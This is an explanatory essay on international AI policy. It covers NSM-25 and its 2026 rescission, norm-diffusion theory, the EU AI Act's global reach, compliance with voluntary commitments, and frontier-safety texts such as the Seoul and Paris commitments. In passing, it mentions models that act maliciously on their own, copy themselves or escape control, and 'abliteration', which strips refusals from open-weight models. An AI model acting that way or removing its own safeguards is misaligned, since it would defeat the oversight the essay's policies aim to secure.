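# Promoting AI Safety and Human-Rights Norms Internationally While Ensuring Equitable Access

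## Four aims of international AI policy

International AI policy is the part of foreign policy through which governments try to influence how people outside their borders build, use and share artificial intelligence. Its tools include treaties, joint declarations, export licences, foreign aid and agreements to test AI systems together. Much of it concerns *norms*, which are shared expectations about how states or companies should behave, whether or not the law backs them. Most international norms for AI are *soft law*, meaning declarations, principles and voluntary commitments with no legal penalty for breaking them.

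On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a directive to US agencies that put four aims of such a policy into a single sentence. Its full name is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25 for short. In section 5(b) Biden made it American policy, in dealings with the rest of the world over AI, to:

- improve the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems worldwide;
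- spread democratic values, among them respect for human rights, civil liberties and privacy;
- prevent the misuse of AI in national security contexts;
- promote equitable access to AI's benefits.

Biden did not rank the aims or say what to do when they conflict. For example, a rule that keeps advanced chips from a country's army may also keep them from its universities.

Section 5 took up about one of the 21 pages in the official text. Most of the memorandum concerns how the United States means to outcompete China, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In Section 5, Biden's drafters made a historical argument, comparing AI with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, for which the United States helped to build nonproliferation regimes, and with the internet, which governments, companies and civil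 society run together. The two precedents suggest different approaches to access, because nonproliferation keeps a technology out of most hands, while the internet grew by reaching as many people as possible.

### What the terms cover

The first and third aims overlap because the memorandum's definition of *AI safety* includes misuse. Section 7 defines safety as the ways people and organisations limit harm from "the malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". A terrorist's use of a chatbot for help with a pathogen is therefore both a safety problem under the first aim and a misuse problem under the third.

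The overlap also shows in the testing that Biden assigned. His memorandum gave the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two *frontier models*. These are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The testers were to find out whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own. The first two concerns are about what a hostile person might do with a model that works as its developer intended.

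Safety also overlaps with the second aim. Section 5(b) lists "safety" among democratic values, alongside privacy and civil liberties, and Biden wanted the institute's tests to cover discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. There is little support in this text for treating safety and human rights as rival agendas.

*AI security* is a narrower aim: protecting AI systems, including their training data, from attack, theft and damage. A thief would most want a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can run it. The memorandum classes weights as "critical technical artifacts", information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's capabilities. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, so no one needs to steal them, and the developer cannot withdraw them once they are released.

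The fourth aim, equitable access, is the vaguest. Biden did not define the term, and the phrase in section 5(b) refers to access to AI's *benefits*, which a country can enjoy without owning the technology. For example, a clinic can use a diagnostic tool that runs on servers abroad. A broader reading includes a fair distribution of models, skills, compute and influence over the rules among countries. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI.

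Other parts of the White House memorandum of 2024 do cover access to the technology itself, but for chosen recipients. Biden told the National Science Foundation to share computing resources and data with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers who would otherwise lack them. Foreigners could take part as "trusted international collaborators", and the purpose was to keep American research competitive. Biden also committed the government to developing AI jointly with "select allies and partners". Section 3.2 describes other countries' technology-transfer requirements as a "gray-zone" method of obtaining American intellectual property. This warning is harder to reconcile with the fourth aim, because a developing country that wants equitable access may well be seeking technology transfer.

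### Two readings of misuse

The third aim concerns *misuse*, which has no entry in Section 7 and can mean two things. Misuse by others is harmful use of AI by hostile states, criminals or terrorists. Misuse by the state is unlawful or abusive use of AI by a government's own military, intelligence or police agencies. The remedies differ because a government can try to withhold chips and models from an enemy but cannot sensibly withhold them from its own intelligence service. It needs to accept rules on its own agencies' use of AI and have some way to enforce them.

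Much of the memorandum fits the first reading. Biden opened with a warning that misused AI could threaten American security and strengthen authoritarian governments worldwide, and he added a classified annex that deals partly with adversaries' use of AI. In comments published the next day by CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri illustrated the warning with China's exports of AI and surveillance tools to emerging markets. His example shows how easily one case can fit both readings, since Washington sees a rival spreading a dangerous product, while the people under surveillance face misuse by their own police.

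Section 5(c), in which Biden ordered a strategy to pursue the aims, supports the second reading at least as well. The strategy was to "promote the responsible and ethical use of AI in national security contexts". The third aim also uses the phrase "in national security contexts", but here it can only refer to the conduct of armies, police and intelligence services, since no one would try to promote responsible use among terrorists. That conduct had to comply with international law. The strategy also had to advance the memorandum's own norms and practices abroad, many of which are rules for American agencies. Section 4.2 required officials to guard against "intentional or negligent misuse" by their own personnel. Several of the experts who annotated the text for *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, doubted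 that the planned training and guidance would be enough to prevent such misuse.

The text therefore covers both kinds of misuse, and American diplomats were in effect to ask other governments to follow the rules the US government had set for itself. This policy is more demanding than keeping AI from enemies, and it depends on the US government keeping its own rules in place.

### The strategy that was due in February 2025

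The State Department had 120 days to write the strategy, with help from the Pentagon, Commerce, Homeland Security, the US mission to the United Nations and the aid agency USAID. It had to cover allies, competitors and international institutions. Biden did not expect the department to invent norms from nothing, and named existing texts with which they should agree:

- a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 group of large advanced economies released in October 2023;
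- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries;
- a UN General Assembly resolution on AI;
- the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy.

All four are soft law. The new norms also had to match American domestic policy as closely as possible, particularly Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Section 5(c) contains a separate instruction for each aim except equitable access, which was included indirectly through the UN resolution's call to close digital divides between countries.

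The 120-day deadline for the strategy passed on 21 February 2025, and no public copy has appeared. President Donald Trump had taken office a month earlier and, on his first day, revoked the executive order that the norms were supposed to match. The order that replaced it, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed officials to review all actions taken under the revoked order. NSM-25 was still in force in April 2025, when the former White House lawyer Joshua Geltzer said on Just Security's podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* that he presumed the review covered the memorandum.

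A draft of the norms strategy may exist inside the government even though there is no public copy, because Biden required publication of a companion framework on agencies' own use of AI but not of the norms strategy. The strategies that the State Department did publish are different documents. The *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), which refers to a "rights-respecting digital future", came out in May 2024, five months before Biden signed the memorandum. The AI strategy that the department released in September 2025 is largely about giving diplomats AI tools and better data, MeriTalk reported. Meanwhile, the department was breaking up its cyber bureau. Four people familiar with the plan told Cybersecurity Dive that the division promoting international cyber norms would move to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. It seems unlikely that diplomats ever carried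 out the programme of section 5(c) as Biden conceived it.

### The 2026 memorandum

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 through section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced both the earlier memorandum and its accompanying guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. It does not comment on NSM-25's international section.

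NSPM-11 has no counterpart to that section. Its four pillars (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) all concern the American national security agencies. The State Department's one outward-looking task is in section 4(e), which requires the secretary of state to develop a strategy for engaging allies and partners on threats from foreign AI and sharing what American intelligence learns about them. Trump set no deadline for the strategy. In 2024, two years earlier, American diplomats were expected to help write other countries' AI rules. Section 4(e) instead directs the intelligence agencies to study foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security, economic interests or competitiveness.

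The vocabulary changed too. Trump's memorandum defines AI security, reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but not AI safety. It does not use the terms "human rights", "norms" or "equitable access".

The break was less sharp at home. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assessed the change for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in the policy for national security agencies, and his main doubt was whether this White House would carry it out. Trump kept a ban on unlawful surveillance, for instance, though the wording refers to the Constitution, American law and the privacy of American citizens. The privacy group EPIC dismissed such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,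 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Even on Horowitz's more positive view, preventing misuse by the state is now a domestic matter, with no instruction to press other countries on it. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, counted the push for shared international norms among the features of the Biden framework, and less of it remains than of the other features.

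This fits the rest of Trump's foreign policy. According to the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), other countries' affairs concern the United States only when they "directly threaten our interests". In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Helberg left room for coordination on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but the administration had not yet decided how far to go. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had supported cooperation among like-minded nations but objected to vague "codes of conduct" (the first text on Biden's list was a code of conduct) and to Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition.

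Access to American technology has fared better than safety and human-rights norms. The Action Plan promotes American chips, models and applications abroad, which CNAS (2025) describes as a marked change from Biden's heavy reliance on export controls. This can widen access for allies and paying customers, but the plan's main goal is American leadership rather than fair distribution between countries.

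The term for AI in American documents has changed to "super intelligence". *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported in October 2026 on an internal cable that extends the new term to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles.

### Other governments

The four aims always had support outside the United States. The G7, the OECD and the UN General Assembly had adopted their texts before Biden signed the memorandum, and none of those texts lapsed when Trump rescinded it. In the United States, *Regulating AI* (Harris, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, still listed engagement with international efforts to harmonise AI governance among lawmakers' options.

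Few of the others pursue all four aims. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets safety and fundamental-rights requirements that also bind foreign companies selling AI in Europe, but it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, went beyond soft law by opening a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The treaty lets its members exempt activities that protect their national security. China puts more weight on access. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

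## How one government's norm becomes another's

The strategy Biden ordered in 2024 assumed that norms can spread from one government to another. Political scientists have studied how this happens, mostly in fields far from technology. The best-known account, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), draws on the histories of women's suffrage and the laws of war.

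### Emergence, cascade, internalisation

In their account, a norm starts with "norm entrepreneurs", people who try to convince governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to treat medics as neutral. He helped found the organisation that became the Red Cross, which gave him a platform. Domestic pressure matters most at this stage. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations.

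Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others follow quickly, even those that face no pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a cascade, and found that it rarely begins before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Early adopters tend to believe in the norm, while later ones want to gain legitimacy, to belong, or to be well thought of. Some states are also "critical" because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France made land mines, so their support for the 1997 ban counted for more than that of a country that had none.

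Internalisation comes last, when people stop debating the norm and follow it out of habit or professional training. Many norms never get that far. Temperance, for example, never reached a tipping point, although many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned for it.

For AI, emergence would mean that a few governments and campaigners are still trying to convince the rest. In a cascade, governments with no domestic demand for AI rules would adopt them because respectable states have them. Internalisation would mean that engineers test a new model for dangerous capabilities, or a police force checks how a camera system affects people's rights, without thinking of it as a choice.

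On paper, AI norms passed the mark of 65 states, a third of the UN's 193 members, in March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus. But supporting a resolution requires almost nothing of a government, and far fewer states have joined other AI initiatives. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none.

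Finnemore and Sikkink test for a norm by whether governments feel they have to justify breaking it, which is a better test than counting signatures. The United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in Korea, which it would not have had to do without a norm against them. For AI safety norms, Washington and Beijing matter most because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. The norms do badly on this test in Washington, where the Trump administration dropped Biden's without apology. Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes, as Chesterman notes, and the organisers of the 2025 summit replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Most AI safety norms are probably still in the emergence stage, and in the United States they have weakened.

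Norms can spread without the great powers' support. The United States, Russia and China all opposed the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, and the political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that such norms can spread because of this opposition. This route is less promising for model safety, because a state with no frontier developer has no frontier models to make safe, whereas a state that renounces land mines can destroy its own stockpile. Human-rights norms are better suited to it, because any government can restrain its own police.

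### Six channels

A declaration is the easiest way to pass on a norm, and its main effect may be on later texts. The Council of Europe (2024) lists the OECD's AI principles, the G7 code of conduct and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety among the documents that the negotiators of its AI treaty took into account or drew inspiration from.

Treaties bind the states that ratify them, but they are slow and their drafters often leave room for inaction. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state whose existing law is good enough can ratify it without changing anything. Eleven states from outside the Council joined the negotiations, none of them African. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 legal commentary, listed eleven member states, the EU and five other countries among the signatories,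 and reported no ratifications.

Market regulation works on companies first. A government sets conditions for selling to its residents, and foreign firms meet them to keep their customers.

Technical cooperation spreads norms through professions. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how ecologists who wanted to clean up the Mediterranean persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. AI safety institutes that test models together could spread habits similarly, but they have little legal authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in its sample had the power to act on their results.

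A government can use its money to spread norms through aid and procurement. Donors can attach trade or aid conditions, and international bodies such as the World Bank have leverage that campaigners lack over poor states. A public buyer does not need another government's consent. If a health ministry buys only tested systems, every foreign vendor that wants the contract has to have its system tested.

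Example is the least deliberate way that norms spread. Governments copy countries that look successful and texts that are easy to copy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford points out that EU laws are easy to copy because they are detailed and available in many languages. A country with few specialist lawyers can therefore in effect outsource the drafting. Critics cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) object that borrowed rules may not suit a country's social norms, economy or capacity to enforce them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose writing group came mostly from Chinese institutions, offers a rival example. It proposes a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking.

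### The path of the OECD's definition

The definition of an "AI system" illustrates several of these channels, and its wording is precise enough to follow from text to text. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the OECD's first version, from 2019, to a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The OECD's members approved a revision on 8 November 2023. Karathanasis (2023) reported at the time, in *Defining AI Systems*, that Russell was behind the revision too, which makes him a fair example of a norm entrepreneur with an organisation to work from.

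The OECD gave technical reasons for most of the changes. For instance, it added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the principles cover generative AI. It also said the revision was a strategic chance to align its definition with laws then under negotiation, including in the EU and Japan, and so reinforce its "foundational position" in AI governance.

The EU was negotiating its AI Act, and the European Parliament had adopted its own wording that June. The table tracks five elements of the definition.

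| Element | OECD, 2019 | European Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | human-defined | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit |
| Environments | real or virtual | physical or virtual | physical or virtual | physical or virtual | physical or virtual |
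| System "infers" how to generate outputs | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Outputs include "content" | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The new wording on objectives and environments appeared in the Parliament's text five months before the OECD adopted it. The wording on inference, content and adaptiveness moved the other way, from the OECD into the final Act. The order of publication does not prove who thought of a phrase first, since drafts may have circulated privately, but Sun and colleagues also conclude that influence ran in both directions. EU lawmakers wrote in Recital 12 of the Act that the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, partly to win wide acceptance.

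The Council of Europe then took its definition from the OECD's revised text. In its explanatory report, the Council praises the OECD's work and adds that shared terms make it easier for countries to apply several AI agreements at once.

The EU made one substantive change to the OECD's definition. The OECD notes in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy, whereas the Act makes operating "with varying levels of autonomy" part of the test for whether something is an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat it as the second element of that test. They also refer readers to the OECD's explanatory memorandum, so the OECD still has some influence over how officials read EU law.

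This is an easy success for norm diffusion, because many of the same European governments belong to all three organisations and a definition does not oblige anyone to do anything. The definition's flaws also spread. Sun and colleagues found that successive OECD texts blurred the line between an AI model and the larger system built around it, and lawmakers inherited the confusion. The distinction matters in the EU, where model makers and system makers have different legal duties.

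### The Brussels effect

The AI Act is the leading attempt to spread AI norms through a market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which proposed that the EU join the Council of Europe convention, described the Act as "setting a standard globally". The theory behind this hope is in Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which argued that the EU exports its rules without other countries' cooperation. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules to their business worldwide, and *de jure* when foreign governments pass similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply with EU rules lobby for such laws.

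Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions for the effect:

- a consumer market so large that companies cannot afford to leave it;
- the capacity to write and enforce rules;
- the political will to make them strict;
- a target that cannot move away (consumers stay put, while capital can go elsewhere);
- "non-divisibility", meaning that a company finds it impractical or too costly to run one version of its business for Europe and another for everyone else.

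The EU's market is still large and its consumers are not moving. Since 2024 the doubts have been about the other three conditions.

Europe's capacity to write technical standards for the AI Act has fallen short. Companies can follow these standards to show that they meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

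Partly for this reason, the EU amended the Act in mid-2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that smaller organisations get simpler obligations. A foreign company has little reason to rebuild its hiring software early for a rule the EU has already postponed, and a foreign parliament that wants to use the Act as a model has to copy a law that is still changing.

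It is less clear whether the political will has gone. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. If so, the strict rules have been delayed but not abandoned. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* warns of a different danger, that lawmakers may grow so confident of their global influence that they neglect good regulatory practice.

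The delays also left in place the part of the Act with the best chance of a global effect, the chapter on general-purpose models. It has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. The EU even added prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, against uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This combination of delays and new prohibitions probably fits research cited by Finnemore and Sikkink, which suggests that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. Faked sexual images have more obvious victims than missing quality-management procedures do.

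Non-divisibility is the most disputed condition. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments. Christoph argues that AI compliance divides easily, because a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures, which cost little next to the model itself. Iradukunda argues that companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model and maintaining a separate model for each market would be expensive. The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different duties, since a company can limit the paperwork to Europe, but changes to how a model behaves are more likely to reach everyone who uses it.

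Privacy law is a test of the theory because Bradford cites it as a field where companies find it technically hard to separate their markets. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) visited 525 popular websites from several countries and counted their connections to companies that track users. The sites made on average 50.5% fewer of these connections when visited from Germany and Spain than from countries outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country. Others showed them mainly in the EU, and some showed none anywhere. EU law clearly changed what the sites did, but they found it easy to separate their markets. Much of the benefit therefore stopped at the EU's border, which the paper calls a "Brussels shield".

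There is less to measure for the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the vocabulary of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, but that only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is little evidence of the Act's eventual reach, because the rules for general-purpose models had applied for only about three months when the study came out, and a privacy policy is an unusual place to discuss them.

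The *de jure* effect looks weak so far. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI, as of July 2026, in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But the other governments have adopted the subjects of the EU's rules without its legal obligations. Only 22% of the provisions across all twenty jurisdictions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

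Even where the Brussels effect works, it may not spread norms in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that companies may comply simply to manage risk, without accepting the values behind the rule. Companies that act only because of a legal deadline can then delay if the deadline is postponed. The Act also excludes national security, so it does not press armies and intelligence agencies to comply.

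### Whether promises change conduct

Human-rights treaties provide the longest record of governments keeping and breaking their promises. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally behaved better than those that had not. But once she controlled for other differences between countries, ratification often made no visible difference, and in some cases was associated with worse behaviour than expected. She argued that governments get credit for signing, while hardly anyone checks whether they comply.

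Beth Simmons, a political scientist, was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She modelled both why governments ratify treaties and what they do afterwards, and found that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens there have a reason to invoke a treaty and some chance of being heard, in court or in the streets. For AI, this suggests that a binding convention could matter most where there are judges and journalists to use it; a non-binding declaration is much less useful to them.

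Part of Hathaway's result may come from changes in how countries were scored. Christopher Fariss argued in 2018 that human-rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, so the same conduct earned a worse score in later years. When he corrected for this, countries that ratified treaties showed more respect for rights. AI researchers face a similar difficulty. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but nobody can tell from the totals how much of the rise reflects more harm rather than more use or better reporting.

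The record for G7 pledges looks better, though it depends on how compliance is scored. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto gives each member +1 for keeping a commitment, 0 for partial progress and −1 for failure, then converts the average to a percentage, which over the long run is about three-quarters. On this scale, a government that only partly kept every promise would score 50%. G7 leaders also write their own promises, many of them vague. In an older study, George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels examined only measurable economic pledges from 1975 to 1989 and found compliance of roughly a third.

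In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen AI companies on their public record of keeping voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. For securing model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers could only count what companies had disclosed, so a company that secured its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero.

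Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Signatories were to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve were among the twenty signatories (60%). Publishing a policy is easier than following it, and the count does not show whether the companies followed theirs.

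None of these percentages measures what a commitment caused, because governments and companies tend to commit to what they already plan to do. If twelve of twenty companies had already decided to publish a safety policy, and all twenty then signed a pledge that only those twelve kept, the compliance rate would be 60% but the pledge would have had no effect. Compliance rates can also understate a norm's effect, as Hathaway's cases suggest, when governments with bad records sign because it is an easy way to look better. Low compliance among those governments would not prove that the norm was useless to the other signatories.

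The timing of publication partly resolves this problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot have caused those. Most of the others, including Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's, appeared within a few weeks of the February 2025 deadline. The pledge probably led these companies to publish, or at least to publish sooner, although they also knew that EU rules for general-purpose models were coming that August.

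The web-tracking study has a stronger design because it compares each website with itself. The owners' intentions are the same whether the visitor is in Madrid or outside the EU, so the gap in tracking is much more likely to come from the law, although differences between advertising markets could explain some of it. Researchers could test AI the same way by sending identical dangerous requests to one company's model from inside and outside the EU and checking whether the safeguards differ.

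## What AI safety and security norms require

The main international texts on AI safety and security ask the developers of frontier models to do five things:

- test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it;
- set *risk thresholds*, meaning levels of danger that the developer will not exceed, and act on them;
- protect the model's weights from theft;
- report serious incidents;
- let outsiders evaluate the model.

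No single text contains all five, and the four texts below are not legally binding. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding version. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, mitigate risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

### Four texts and their signatories

The oldest text is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* of October 2023 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan). It sets out eleven actions as "voluntary guidance". Universities and public bodies, as well as companies, can endorse it. The G7 governments promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD but let each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way.

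The sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK government, which announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, highlighted the two least typical signatories, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the full wording.

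The two texts of 2026 came from governments alarmed by recent incidents. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. Leaders or foreign ministers of eighteen other countries signed it at the start, as did the president of the European Commission. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan were among the first signatories, so the initiative was not only European. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). No company was among the first signatories, although the first of the call's three demands is addressed to companies.

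President Emmanuel Macron of France obtained signatures from governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, because the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer listed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Five of the nine companies had also signed at Seoul. The other eleven original Seoul signatories, including Amazon, xAI and Zhipu, did not sign in Paris.

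The table compares the four texts.

| Duty | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | yes, and at other stages | yes, and during training "as appropriate" | yes, described as "mandatory" | no explicit duty; a common evaluation framework is to follow |
| Set thresholds and act on them | no | yes, each company sets its own | states to meet when models cross thresholds, which nobody has yet set | no |
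| Protect weights | yes | yes | no | no |
| Report serious incidents | "work towards" it | no, only general information sharing | yes, through governments | yes in principle, with the scope left open |
| Accept outside evaluation | yes | yes, "as appropriate" | yes, with "sufficient access" | yes, "where appropriate" |

### What the duties ask for, and who could check

The Hiroshima code has the longest list of risks to test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, and threats to democratic values and human rights. The Paris signatories focused more narrowly on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Neither 2026 text mentions human rights, though the Call for Control refers to international law. In 2023, one document covered both safety and human rights, but diplomats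 have since started to separate them.

A foreign government can check some of this testing by buying access to a released model and repeating the published tests. But released models usually refuse dangerous requests, so testers need the developer's help to learn what a model could do for someone who has got around those refusals, unless the model is open-weight. The Call for Control asks *companies* to make the testing mandatory, which is a weaker demand than it seems because a company can only bind its own staff. It asks governments for common standards and does not mention legislation.

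Thresholds are the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. A company has to:

1. define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with examples;
2. monitor how close its models are to that point;
3. explain which safeguards would keep the risk below it;
4. in the extreme, refrain from developing or deploying the model if no safeguards would be enough.

For instance, a company might decide not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon unless safeguards reliably block such help. The commitments also say that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which gives outsiders a standard to judge the company against. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text lets its approach "evolve" if it publishes its reasons. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise it,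 explain why, and still claim to have kept its promise.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop common risk thresholds. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, records that the United States and Britain were among the 27, that China was not, and that the target date was the French summit of early 2025. Twenty-one months after that summit, the Paris Call still had no shared risk thresholds, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it toothless.

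The duty to protect model weights is the hardest to verify from abroad. The text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks for secure storage, limited access and a programme to detect insider threats, and the Seoul signatories promised to invest in similar protection. A company that published the details of its defences would help thieves, and the lack of a known theft proves little, so in practice a foreign government has to rely on the developer's home government or on its own spies. The Paris Call omits this duty, despite the word "security" in its title. It acknowledges the danger of "abliteration" (editing an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests) but contains no specific promise about it.

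A foreign government has some evidence of its own about an AI incident if the victims are on its territory, but governments have no agreed definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024, while the World Internet Conference, using data from the OECD's monitor, counts over 7,900. A duty to report "serious" incidents means little until governments agree on what to count. The Paris signatories recognised this and want to align their classifications, but they promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with shared reporting.

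Outside evaluation could make up for several of these gaps, since an evaluator with enough access can check both the testing and the thresholds. It is easy to confirm that an evaluation took place, but harder to establish that it was good. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning to governments that plan to rely on such evaluations.

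The Paris Call is inconsistent on third-party evaluation. In one paragraph, all the signatories commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the oversight of national authorities. A few paragraphs later, the developers promise to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company that already gives access to a few chosen testers could probably satisfy the second passage without changing anything.

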